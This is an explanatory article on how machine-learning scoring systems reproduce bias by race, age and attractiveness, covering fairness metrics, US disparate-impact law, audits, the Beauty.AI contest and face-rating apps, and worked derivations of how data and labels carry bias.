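# How machine-learning systems reproduce discriminatory standards of race, age and attractiveness

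## How automated scoring works and how differences between groups are measured

Employers, banks, hospitals, police forces and app makers use machine-learning systems to score people. A score may estimate how well an applicant would do a job, how likely a borrower is to repay a loan, how much care a patient needs, whether two photographs show the same person, or how attractive other people would find a face. To build such a system, engineers give a program thousands of past cases, and the program adjusts itself until its scores fit the recorded answers, so the engineers don't have to write the scoring rules themselves. The cases are usually past decisions, human ratings or images from the web, so a preference in them for one race, for youth or for a certain kind of face can carry over into the scores. Researchers call the result algorithmic bias. The term covers several different faults,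 and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how scores are produced and a little arithmetic.

### From examples to a decision

An imaginary company receives more job applications than its recruiters can read and wants software to do the first sort. Its engineers first gather training data, the examples the model will learn from, which in this case are 10,000 old applications. These leave out people who never applied, perhaps because the company never advertised where they would look. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) traces faults through each stage of building a model and uses the term "representation bias" for those that arise while developers define and sample a population.

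Each example then needs a label, the answer attached to it. The company could use its recruiters' past decisions to invite or reject, supervisors' ratings of the people it hired, or records of who stayed for a year. The ratings and the records of who stayed exist only for people who got the job, so using either one leaves every rejected applicant out of the data. The chosen label becomes the target, the quantity that the model will predict. The company wants good employees, but no file records that quality directly, so every option is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Suresh and Guttag place measurement bias at this step. A model trained on the recruiters' past decisions will predict what the recruiters would have decided, whatever their reasons were.

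Next comes fitting. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns an application into a score between 0 and 1. Software changes those numbers until the scores lie as close as possible to the labels, on average. One common version minimises the mean squared error:

average error = (1/n) × Σ (label − score)²

Here n is the number of examples, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose 90% of the applications come from group A and 10% from group B. The average error is 0.9 × (A's error) + 0.1 × (B's error), so a one-point improvement for A lowers the average as much as a nine-point improvement for B. The formula contains no term for equal errors across groups. If the two groups need different patterns and the model can learn only one, it will mostly fit A. Suresh and Guttag use the term "aggregation bias" for the inappropriate pooling of distinct populations.

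A company needs a rule to turn applicants' scores into decisions. It can invite everyone who scores above a threshold, so that the number of invitations depends on how good the pool is. It can also rank the applicants and take a fixed number, such as the top 50, which makes an applicant's chances depend on who else applied. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a typical arrangement in which software sorts applicants into job categories, gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and compares the score with a threshold to produce a recommendation.

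US regulators have long distinguished between using a test as a pass/fail screen and using it to rank people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), evidence strong enough to justify the screen may be too weak to justify the ranking if ranking excludes more people from some group than the screen would.

Beauty scoring and face matching follow the same steps with different data. In beauty scoring, which researchers call facial beauty prediction, the examples are photographs, and the label the system learns to predict is usually the average rating that a panel of people gave each face. A face-matching system turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together, and reports a match when two embeddings are closer than some threshold. A match can be checked against whether the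 photographs show the same person, but a beauty score can only be checked against the panel's ratings.

### Three things people call bias

A face-matching system has unequal accuracy if it makes more mistakes about one group than another, for example if it mistakes two strangers for the same person more often when they are elderly than when they are young. Everyone can agree on what a mistake is in this case, and a more accurate system would be fairer.

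Suppose the company's job score leads it to invite 30% of one group and 20% of another. This unequal outcome can occur whether or not the score is equally accurate for both groups. The same gap could arise because the groups differ in the skills the job needs, because the target is a poor proxy for those skills, or because the model fits one group badly.

A beauty score can be biased in a way that an accuracy test cannot detect, because the test only checks whether the model matches human ratings. If a panel rates lighter-skinned faces higher and a model reproduces its ratings perfectly, the model's error is zero for every group, but its scores repeat the panel's preference. Training on more ratings from the same panel would not remove that preference. The same problem can occur in hiring when a model is trained on past recruiting decisions.

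Researchers classify this case as historical bias. According to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), it can get into data even when the sampling and the choice of features are perfect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as a dependence between a task-relevant variable and a sensitive characteristic that in principle should not exist. Applying this definition requires a moral judgment, because data can show that ratings fall with darker skin or with age but not whether they should.

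### The measures, worked on one table

In an invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. A model scores each applicant either 0.8 or 0.2, and the company selects everyone who gets 0.8. Assume, unrealistically, that someone later finds out which of the 200 could do the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected, able to do the job (true positives) | 24 | 16 |
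| Selected, not able (false positives) | 6 | 4 |
| Rejected, able (false negatives) | 14 | 16 |
| Rejected, not able (true negatives) | 56 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

All the standard measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ everyone in the group | 30/100 = 30% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 |
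| False positive rate | false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) | 6/62 = 9.7% | 4/68 = 5.9% |
| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ (false negatives + true positives) | 14/38 = 37% | 16/32 = 50% |
| Calibration at score 0.8 | able people with that score ÷ everyone with that score | 24/30 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Calibration at score 0.2 | same | 14/70 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ everyone in the group | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |

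A score is calibrated when it means the same probability in every group. In symbols, P(able | score = s, group A) = P(able | score = s, group B) for every score s. This model is exactly calibrated, so an applicant who scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of being able to do the job, whichever group they belong to. It is also right equally often about both groups. The model could be called unbiased on either ground, but it rejects half of the applicants in group B who can do the job, compared with 37% in group A. More people in A than in B are able to do the job (38 against 32), and when groups differ like that, an imperfect score cannot in general equalise all three measures at once.

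Some researchers measure the difference between groups by subtracting rates rather than dividing them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) use two such measures. The statistical parity difference is the disadvantaged group's selection rate minus the other group's (here −0.10), and the average odds difference is the average of the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate (here about −0.085). They also note that several of the best-known investigations used different measures. The news organisation ProPublica compared true and false positive rates in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Obermeyer and colleagues used calibration to find racial bias in a health-care algorithm, and Buolamwini and Gebru compared the accuracy of facial analysis systems across groups.

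The type of error that causes harm depends on how the system is used. A false negative in hiring denies a capable person a job, and a false positive in a police face search can put an innocent person under suspicion.

Every measure in the table except the selection rate and the impact ratio has two practical limits. An employer usually doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected could have done the work, so it cannot compute a real false negative rate from its own files. Also, an "error" is a difference between the model's prediction and the label, so if the labels come from prejudiced supervisors, a low error rate means that the predictions match those supervisors' judgments.

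### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines contain a rule of thumb for interpreting the impact ratio. If a race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate is below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate, US enforcement agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for a disproportionate effect on a group. The invented company's ratio of 0.67 is below this threshold, and the company would have had to select 24 people from group B to reach 0.8.

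A gap that satisfies the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a gap that breaks the rule may not count if the numbers are small. The invented company is a borderline case. If both groups really had the same 25% chance of selection, a gap of at least ten percentage points would still occur by chance about 12% of the time with 100 people in each group, but almost never with 1,000 in each.

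Selection rates of 3% and 2% give the same ratio, 0.67, as rates of 30% and 20%, although far fewer people are affected. If the company compared rejection rates instead of selection rates, the ratio would be 70/80 = 0.875, which would seem acceptable.

Under the Guidelines, the agencies will not usually examine the separate parts of a hiring process that has no adverse impact as a whole. A skewed automated screen can therefore go unexamined when a later stage offsets the difference. The Guidelines also do not cover age discrimination.

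### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law distinguishes two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when a company programs its model to mark down Black applicants. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A model that relies on postcodes might do this. The Supreme Court read the second theory into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, the employer in that case required a high-school education or a pass on an intelligence test, though neither had much to do with job performance and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. A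 disparate-impact claim now has three steps. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A separate statute covers age, and neither statute covers attractiveness.

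The federal government is challenging the second theory, disparate impact. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to give such claims low priority before the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion, dated June 9, 2026. The opinion, which leaves aside age claims, concludes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has interpreted the law unconstitutionally by basing liability on effects alone. It says disparate impact should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. That reading would matter a great deal for learned scores, which can differ between groups without anyone intending it.

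The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII and that private and state-law claims survive it. The EEOC plans to rescind its own part of the Guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that a final rule was projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Selection rates and impact ratios are also used outside federal enforcement. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) included both in its own audit rules for hiring tools.

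### What an auditor can see

An audit is a structured evaluation of a system against a standard, done so that someone can hold its makers or users to account. The company may audit the system itself or pay a contractor to do it, or an outsider such as a journalist, academic or regulator may audit it. The findings depend heavily on what the auditor can access.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit test cases and look at the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model itself, including its internal numbers. Grey-box access is partial access that falls between the two. Outside-the-box access adds the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

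An auditor can run a paired test just by submitting cases to the system, without the company's cooperation. The two cases in each pair are identical except for one trait, such as the name on a résumé. If the scores differ consistently, that is strong evidence that the trait caused the difference. But the auditor chooses the cases, and Casper and colleagues warn that this choice can skew the conclusions. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rest on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. With this method, the auditor also cannot examine the parts of the system separately or trace a bias back to the labels.

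Cen and Alur conclude that even an auditor who has the training data almost always needs at least the ability to query the trained model. The same data can yield many different models, depending on developers' other choices, and these models may differ in fairness as well as accuracy. A skewed dataset is therefore a reason for suspicion, but the auditor still has to test the system. Their conclusion is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that querying alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

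For group measures, though, an auditor needs little data, provided the numbers are large. The four counts in the invented table are enough to calculate every rate in it. Zaccour and colleagues cite a Dutch case from 2021 in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts, split by gender, for a childcare-benefit fraud algorithm. The institute's analysis was still used in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

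Small samples can make an audit misleading. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, using records of more than 25,000 people on parole in Georgia. When the true gap between Black and white people was seven percentage points, more than 10% of audits with samples of 1,000 people identified the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did 25% of those with samples of 500. Running the model on records that lacked a single important variable could also mislead the auditor. Strongly biased models were much harder to misjudge, so the risk is greatest when the gap is moderate and an honest auditor with a small sample may clear a system that discriminates.

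### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Research on discriminatory scoring draws on several sorts of evidence, and each supports a different sort of claim.

- A case report can establish that a system produced a certain result on a certain occasion. It rarely reveals how often that happens, or why.
- A mathematical argument establishes what must follow if its assumptions hold. Someone still has to check them against real systems.
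- Measurements of datasets and models can establish who is in the training data, how human ratings differ by group, and whether a model's scores follow the same pattern. They do not reveal what anyone does with the scores.
- A controlled experiment, such as a paired test, can establish that race, age or looks changed the output with everything else held fixed. The cases are the experimenter's own, so the size of the effect among real applicants may be different.
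- Accuracy tests can establish unequal error rates where there is a fact to check, as in face matching. They cannot detect a prejudice that is already in the labels.
- Outcome records from lenders or hospitals can establish how large the gaps are among real people. Blaming the system for a gap takes more, because the groups may differ in ways that the records omit.
- Court and audit files can bring out details of working systems that outsiders could not otherwise obtain. A complaint contains allegations until a court rules on them, and a compulsory audit may contain little beyond the figures that the law demands.

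## Case reports on automated beauty contests and appearance-scoring products

In 2016 a small company ran an online beauty contest, Beauty.AI, in which people sent in selfies and software chose the winners. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, and newspapers around the world reported that the judging algorithms were racist. The algorithms may have been racist, but the list of winners is weaker evidence of this than most of the coverage implied. The contest also favoured people who looked young, a preference that got much less attention although the organisers had written it into the judging criteria.

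### The contest and its five algorithms

Youth Laboratories, a company based in Russia and Hong Kong that developed tools for studying ageing, organised the contest. Business Insider India's *Here are the winners of the first beauty contest judged by AI* (2016) reported that the company had six staff and that its main product was RYNKL, a wrinkle-measuring app that some plastic surgery providers had licensed. Nvidia and Microsoft were among the sponsors.

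The company presented the contest as a way to avoid human prejudice. Its business development manager, Olga Kairova, called existing beauty contests "very biased and limited" in BigDATAwire's *Beauty Contest Features Algorithmic Judges* (2015). Men and women would compete separately, in five age brackets, without make-up, beards or glasses. Co-founder Anastasia Georgievskaya told Digital Trends (2016) that this format was fairer than the usual contest for women between 20 and 30, because "people are beautiful at every age".

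There were in fact two contests. The organisers' press release *Beauty.AI 1.0 Announces the First Humans Judged by a Robot Jury* (2016) gave the results of a small one in February, with over 5,000 entrants and three algorithms. The 44 winners came from Beauty.AI 2.0, which ended in August and which many reporters called the first. It used five algorithms:

- RYNKL scored wrinkles, comparing each entrant with others in the same age group.
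- PIMPL scored pimples and pigmentation, using a technique called blob detection.
- Symmetry Master scored the symmetry of the face.
- AntiAgeist scored the gap between an entrant's real age and the age that neural networks estimated from the photograph. As Runway Live's *New robot AntiAgeist to help judge Beauty.AI 2.0* (2016) explains, it came from Insilico Medicine, a drug-discovery company. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, was also Beauty.AI's chief science officer.
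- MADIS scored similarity to professional models and actors. According to the Daily Mail's *Is AI RACIST?* (2016), it compared entrants with people of their own age and ethnic group. Business Insider India adds that one part of it used an average of the faces in the database and another part used their distinctive traits.

CEW's *Are you ready to let a robot judge your looks?*, an account of a later talk by Georgievskaya, says the contest's "ideal beauty" was an average of 905 models and actors. It is unclear how the organisers combined the five scores into one ranking.

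### Where the reports disagree

Reporters agree that there were 44 winners and that one had dark skin, but they differ on how many were white. Quartz's *When artificial intelligence judges a beauty contest, white people win* counted 36. Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016) described everyone as white except six Asians, which would make 38 of them white, or 37 if the dark-skinned winner was not one of the six.

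Reports of the number of entrants differ by a factor of a hundred. The Guardian's *A beauty contest was judged by AI* (2016), which Haverford College reposted, gave roughly 6,000, while Motherboard, Quartz and TechSpot gave 600,000. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Digital Trends used it in its interview with the co-founder and the contest six months earlier had drawn about 5,000. Motherboard also reported that the 1% of entrants who came from Africa numbered 9,000, but 1% of 600,000 is 6,000. CEW's figure of 12,000 may combine the two contests.

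Motherboard also described three algorithms, for symmetry, wrinkles and apparent age. These match three of the five above, so Motherboard probably omitted the other two. One of those is MADIS, and that omission matters because MADIS is the only one that compared entrants with faces somebody had already picked for their looks. It also makes Motherboard's statement that the algorithms did not evaluate skin colour hard to assess, since MADIS had to sort people by ethnic group before it could compare them.

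### What the organisers said went wrong

The organisers gave several explanations. Konstantin Kiselev, Youth Laboratories' chief technology officer, told Motherboard that the wrinkle algorithm might be biased because its database had many more white people than Indian people. Zhavoronkov said much the same about the data in general, and told Motherboard that the software sometimes discarded selfies of dark-skinned people when the lighting was too dim.

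Developers can easily miss such faults. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford, told The Guardian that an algorithm could fail Native Americans, about 2% of the US population, and still be 98% accurate.

Kiselev and Georgievskaya also attributed the result to who entered. Kiselev said that 75% of entrants were European and white, 7% came from India and 1% from Africa, and he thought that few people in India and Africa had heard of the contest. In Cosmetics Business' *‘Racist’ result of robot-judged Beauty.AI contest causes uproar*, Georgievskaya called the shortage of entries from some ethnic groups the main reason for the result. If this explanation is correct, the algorithms could have treated everyone alike and still produced a mostly white list.

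### Could the mix of entrants explain the winners?

Suppose that the 7% from India and the 1% from Africa were the only dark-skinned entrants, and that the organisers had drawn 44 names out of a hat. The expected number of dark-skinned winners is 44 × 0.08, or about 3.5. The chance of getting one or none is

0.92^44 + 44 × 0.08 × 0.92^43 ≈ 0.0255 + 0.0976 ≈ 0.123

or about one in eight. That is unusual but not very surprising. The dispute over 6,000 or 600,000 entrants makes no real difference here, because the result depends on the share of dark-skinned entrants and the number of winners.

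The count of white winners leads to a similar conclusion. If winners were drawn at random from a pool that was 75% white, 36 or more would be white about 19% of the time, and 38 or more about 5% of the time.

Of the contest's 6,000 entrants, one of the 480 with dark skin won, compared with 43 of the 5,520 others. This gives an impact ratio of 0.27, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But the ratio is based on only one dark-skinned winner, and two more would have raised it above the threshold.

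The 8% is the shakiest assumption. Kiselev's figures leave 17% of the entrants unaccounted for, and some of those people presumably had dark skin too. Digital Trends lists the United States among the countries that sent the most entries, and a Black American would not appear in the African 1%. On the other hand, reporters judged the winners' skin by eye and might not have counted every Indian entrant as dark-skinned. The answer changes a lot with the share:

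| Dark-skinned share of entrants | Expected dark-skinned winners | Chance of one or none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.2 | 35% |
| 8% | 3.5 | 12% |
| 12% | 5.3 | 2.5% |
| 15% | 6.6 | 0.7% |

At 12% or 15%, chance becomes a poor explanation.

The calculation also treats the entrants as one pool, whereas the contest had places for five men and five women in each age bracket. Suppose every dark-skinned entrant was under 40, and the two brackets under 40 held 80% of all entrants but only 20 of the 44 winning places. Dark-skinned people would then be 10% of the younger entrants, and the chance of at most one dark-skinned winner would rise to 39%. These proportions are invented, but it's quite plausible that selfie-takers in different countries differed in age.

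The algorithms may still have been biased. If they had halved every dark-skinned entrant's chance of winning, there would have been one or no dark-skinned winners about 45% of the time. If the 8% figure is accurate, the actual result is three or four times as likely under that bias as in a fair contest. This is a reason to suspect bias, but 44 winners are too few to provide much stronger evidence.

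The organisers' admissions are better evidence than the count. If the software rejected dim photographs of dark-skinned people, it treated those entrants worse even if it scored the rest fairly. Rejecting them would also have lowered dark-skinned people's share of the scored faces, so even a fair ranking would have produced fewer dark-skinned winners. Zhavoronkov did not say how many photographs this affected.

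An auditor could settle most of the question by comparing the five scores each entrant received. With hundreds of dark-skinned people to compare with everyone else, the auditor could find out which algorithm, if any, gave the dark-skinned entrants lower scores. Small differences would matter, because fewer than 1% of entrants won. If scores follow a bell curve, a penalty of 0.3 standard deviations, barely visible in the middle of the range, cuts a person's chance of reaching the top 0.7% by more than half.

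The organisers had planned another contest for October 2016. Cosmetics Business reported that they postponed it and promised to check all submitted algorithms for signs of discrimination. According to *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), an academic paper on automated beauty judging, they later relaunched the project as Diversity.AI.

### Which criteria favour youth

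AntiAgeist scored people on the gap between their real and apparent ages, and those who looked younger than they were did better, so a preference for youth was built into its scoring rule. Business Insider India reported that the best score among the winning women aged 18 to 29 went to an 18-year-old whom the software judged to look 13. More varied training data might have made the age estimates more accurate, but even perfectly accurate estimates would not have removed the preference for looking young.

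RYNKL scores people on their wrinkles, which increase with age, so its raw scores favour the young. Comparing people within age groups removes a 25-year-old's advantage over a 65-year-old, but the youngest-looking 65-year-olds still score best in their group.

PIMPL is a mixed case because dark spots tend to build up with age, while pimples are most common in young people. The definition of symmetry doesn't mention age. MADIS could favour youth only through the models and actors in its database. The organisers compared entrants with models of their own age, but this helps only if the database includes enough older models, and modelling agencies mostly hire young people.

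The published descriptions include no equivalent of AntiAgeist for skin colour. No criterion explicitly rewards light skin, so a preference for it would have to come from sparse data, discarded photographs, the choice of models, or a pigmentation detector that misreads darker skin.

The age brackets ensured that older people won prizes. Each bracket had at most ten winners, so no more than 20 of the 44 can have been under 40, although *Server, server in the cloud* describes the winners as "mostly white and young". The contest chose the older winners partly for not looking their age, which suited a company that sold a wrinkle app.

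*Server, server in the cloud* argues more broadly, under the name "computational ageism", that youth becomes a convenient proxy for beauty. Attractiveness is vague and hard to compute, whereas age is a fact that software can estimate well, partly because social media supply huge numbers of photographs with ages attached. As evidence, the paper reports that a simple neural network trained on celebrity photographs identified the label "young" with 78% accuracy but "attractive" with only about 51%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a program that always answered "young" would also score 78% if that share of the faces carried the label. A larger network narrowed the gap to 83% against 76%. The argument is still plausible, and AntiAgeist is an example of it, but the experiment doesn't show that developers substitute youth for beauty.

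### Commercial beauty scores and face-rating apps

Beauty.AI was a publicity event, but companies have also sold or given away similar scores as ordinary products. *Server, server in the cloud* describes HowHot.io, a 2016 service that rated the sexual attractiveness of anyone who uploaded a selfie. Graduate students at a computer vision laboratory at ETH Zurich created the service, which grew out of a dating site.

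The most serious allegation concerns Face++, a commercial face-analysis service that offers beauty scores. The technology site Input, summarising an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, reported that Face++ ranks women with darker complexions and wider noses as less attractive than women with lighter skin and smaller noses. Input attributes this to training photographs that mostly show lighter skin and European features, and says that human assessments of those photographs also shape such scores. More varied photographs would not correct the raters' preferences. Input does not report how many faces were tested or how large the gap was.

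A writer for The Michigan Daily tried prettyscale.com, a site that lists a face's flaws, and got the result "wide nose". The writer then submitted stock photographs of men of different races, and the site listed the same flaw for all except the white man. Because there was only one photograph per race, differences between the individual men could explain the result. But a nose is only wide relative to some standard. If the site uses one standard for everybody and takes it from European faces, it will mark down groups with wider noses by design, much as a raw wrinkle score marks down older people.

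A writer at Digital Camera World uploaded a photograph of herself without make-up to AttractivenessTest.com and got 7.39 out of 10. A photograph with make-up got 8.51. This is close to a paired test because the face is the same, but the photographs may also have differed in lighting or expression. She guessed that the developers had trained the model on pictures of women wearing make-up, which is possible but hard to check from outside.

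Other products score skin rather than the whole face. HiMirror, a "smart mirror" described by Dazed, combines eight attributes, including fine lines, wrinkles and dark spots, into a score from 1 to 100. Its founder calls 90 a healthy score. Unless the company adjusts for age, an older person with healthy skin will tend to score below 90.

The sellers often stand to gain from a low score. CEW reports that RYNKL gives users a wrinkle score and then recommends skin care from partner brands, and Input describes facial assessment tools that even recommend surgery. It is unclear whether people act on this advice, and the press accounts contain almost no figures on how many people use these products, how old the users are, or how a bad score affects them. Input mentions scholars' warnings about teenagers' self-esteem and mental health, but these are not measurements of the apps' effects.

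Lauren Rhue, a researcher at the University of Maryland, raises a different problem in Maryland Today. People disagree about which faces are attractive, but an app applies a single standard to everyone who uses it.

### Written rules about looks

Platforms can also disadvantage people for their looks without scoring faces. Input reports that in 2020 ByteDance, which owned TikTok, was criticized for a memo calling for the suppression of videos of people deemed "ugly" because of their age, weight or skin texture. Because the rule explicitly lists these traits, its preference can be identified without statistics. In its brief account, Input does not report how often anyone applied the rule, in which countries or for how long, and does not list race among the traits.

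Rhue notes, in an article from the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, that TikTok, Instagram and Facebook have denied using beauty-scoring algorithms. She argues that their recommendation algorithms often gauge attractiveness anyway, because what is already popular on a platform such as Instagram looks much like a model's portfolio. If she is right, software that promotes whatever people already watch could keep favouring the same faces even after a company withdrew a memo like ByteDance's.

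## How data and criteria carry bias into scores, in theory

Beauty.AI's organisers blamed a database with too few Indian faces, but the contest also rewarded people for looking younger than their age, and adding photographs would not have changed that. A preference can get into a score in at least seven ways, which need different remedies. We can derive each one with a few invented numbers. The derivations show only what follows from their assumptions, so finding the size of an effect in a working system requires measurement.

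### Too few examples

Take a model so simple that it predicts a single number, c, for every applicant. Group A supplies 90% of the examples and its correct value is a. Group B supplies 10% and its correct value is b. The average squared error is

E(c) = 0.9(a − c)² + 0.1(b − c)²

Setting the slope to zero gives c = 0.9a + 0.1b. The prediction is off by 0.1 × |a − b| for A and by nine times as much, 0.9 × |a − b|, for B. If a is 40 and b is 60, the model predicts 42 for everybody, 2 points too high for A and 18 too low for B. If the two values were swapped, the model would overrate B by 18 points. Under-representation produces large errors for the small group, but it doesn't determine their direction.

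Real models have many adjustable numbers and can often fit a separate pattern to each group. The small group is still at a disadvantage because its pattern rests on less data and takes longer to learn. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. In a model with two numbers, one per group, and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.82 for A, the larger group, and by 0.98 for B. After 20 steps, A has 2% of its original error left and B has 67%. B needs about 196 steps to reach 2%, so an engineer who stops when the average looks good will stop too early for B.

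Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, prove a version of this for a broad class of models. When the minority contributes little to the total error, the best solution for everyone lies very close to a "stereotypical" solution that ignores the minority, and training between the two is very slow. They tested this on an image-classification task with a minority of about 3%. Starting from a network fitted to the majority alone, training needed another 469 passes through the data on average, although the network's weights changed by only 0.6%. A standard training budget is a few hundred passes.

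Suresh and Guttag point out that a model may fit a small group badly even when the sample is perfectly representative, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only 5% of the sample. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), presented to the EEOC, describes a similar problem in hiring. If a company's few excellent older employees have different credentials from its many excellent younger ones, a model is unlikely to value the older workers' credentials as highly.

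### Biased labels

Imagine that 80 of a panel's 100 raters are under 30 and give a certain older face 4 out of 10, while the other 20 are over 60 and give it 6. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean rating, 4.4. In general,

prediction = Σ (share of raters of type k) × (average rating by type k)

so the score inherits both the mix of raters and their tastes. Reversing the mix to 20 and 80 raises the same face to 5.6 without anyone changing their mind. Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same kind of panel makes the estimate of 4.4 more precise, but it stays at 4.4.

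Suresh and Guttag contrast two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she adds more photographs of women. The other has a model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, that rarely rates women as suitable. Adding more women to his data doesn't help, because the new examples come with the same kind of ratings.

Past hiring decisions can carry prejudice in the same way. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer that consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions may learn to mark down some women and Black applicants. The model would still perform well on standard validity tests, because the developer has no unbiased data to compare it with.

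### The choice of target

A call centre wants to hire good agents. Its younger agents take 50 calls a day and solve 60% of callers' problems. Its older agents take 40 calls a day and solve 75%. A model that predicts calls per day will favour younger applicants, and one that predicts the share of problems solved will favour older ones. Both groups solve 30 problems a day, so a model that predicts that number will favour neither. Even if all three models are perfectly accurate, the age gap in scores depends on which measure the company chose.

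The gap between a target and what it is meant to measure can also differ between groups. If 10% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police catch 30% of offenders in one and 60% in the other, the arrest rates are 3% and 6%. A perfect predictor of arrest will rate the second neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. Using health costs as a stand-in for medical need can cause the same problem.

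Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this mismatch among the recurring flaws of systems that base decisions about people on predictions. It is also one of the easier flaws to catch early. Barocas and Selbst observe that a "good" employee can be defined in many defensible ways, and that developers can try several definitions and compare their effects on protected groups before choosing one.

### Proxies

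Deleting race from the data rarely removes the information, because other inputs carry it too. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of group A live in the north of a city while 80% of group B live in the south. Guessing a person's group from their postcode alone is then right 80% of the time. Using the majority vote of five clues of that strength is right 94% of the time, if the clues are independent within each group. Age is even easier to infer, because a graduation year nearly determines it.

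The effect on scores depends on the labels. Suppose past recruiters gave members of A an average of 60 points and equally good members of B an average of 50. A model given only the postcode predicts 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 for the north and 52 for the south. Across both areas, members of A average 56.8 and members of B average 53.2, so 3.6 points of the recruiters' 10-point penalty remain after the deletion. With all five clues, about 8.1 points remain. Adding inputs usually makes a model more accurate, but here it also restores most of the penalty.

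Cofone concludes in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that the law requires a developer to ignore race to avoid disparate treatment but to consider it to avoid disparate impact.

Proxies are harder to judge when they predict something real. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would quit. The distance between home and work was one of its best predictors, but Evolv dropped it because residential segregation ties distance to race. Other companies kept using it. There is no formula for how strongly an input must correlate with race before an employer should give it up.

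### Selective labels and feedback

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing a lending model on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate and fair it is for everyone who applies.

Records of past decisions can mislead even an engineer who is trying to be fair. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 creditworthy applicants, 50 with strong files and 50 with thin ones. In the past, the bank lent to all 100 in A, but in B it lent to the 50 with strong files and only 10 with thin ones. A new model approves only strong files, so it approves 50% of the creditworthy people in each group. But the bank's records identify only past borrowers as creditworthy, so the model appears to approve 50 out of 100 in A and 50 out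 of 60, or 83%, in B. An engineer who equalises the recorded rates will cut B's approvals from 50 to 30. The records then show 50% for both groups, but the true rate is 50% in A and 30% in B.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, if a past policy screened one group more harshly, a fairness correction computed from that policy's records will leave the group at a disadvantage. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, add that a common check, comparing the share of qualified people accepted in each group, is uninformative when the data cover only accepted people. The share is then 100% in every group, however many qualified people the system rejected.

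The outcomes then become the next training set. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn that contains balls for two neighbourhoods. Each day a randomly drawn ball decides where an officer goes. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball for that neighbourhood goes into the urn. Let the true crime rates be 10% in A and 11% in B. The odds that the next new ball is for B are

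(B's balls ÷ A's balls) × (0.11 ÷ 0.10)

These odds are always 10% higher than B's current odds in the urn, so B's share tends to rise, and in the long run B gets all the patrols. If the crime rates are equal, the share settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls. If each neighbourhood starts with one ball, every final split is equally likely, so the system doesn't reliably arrive at an even split. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

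Ensign and colleagues name hiring as a parallel, since employers get feedback only on the people they hire. The parallel is loose because the urn model counts crimes found rather than crimes per visit. An employer that tracked the success rate of its hires would avoid the worst of the runaway feedback, but it would still learn nothing about a group it never hires.

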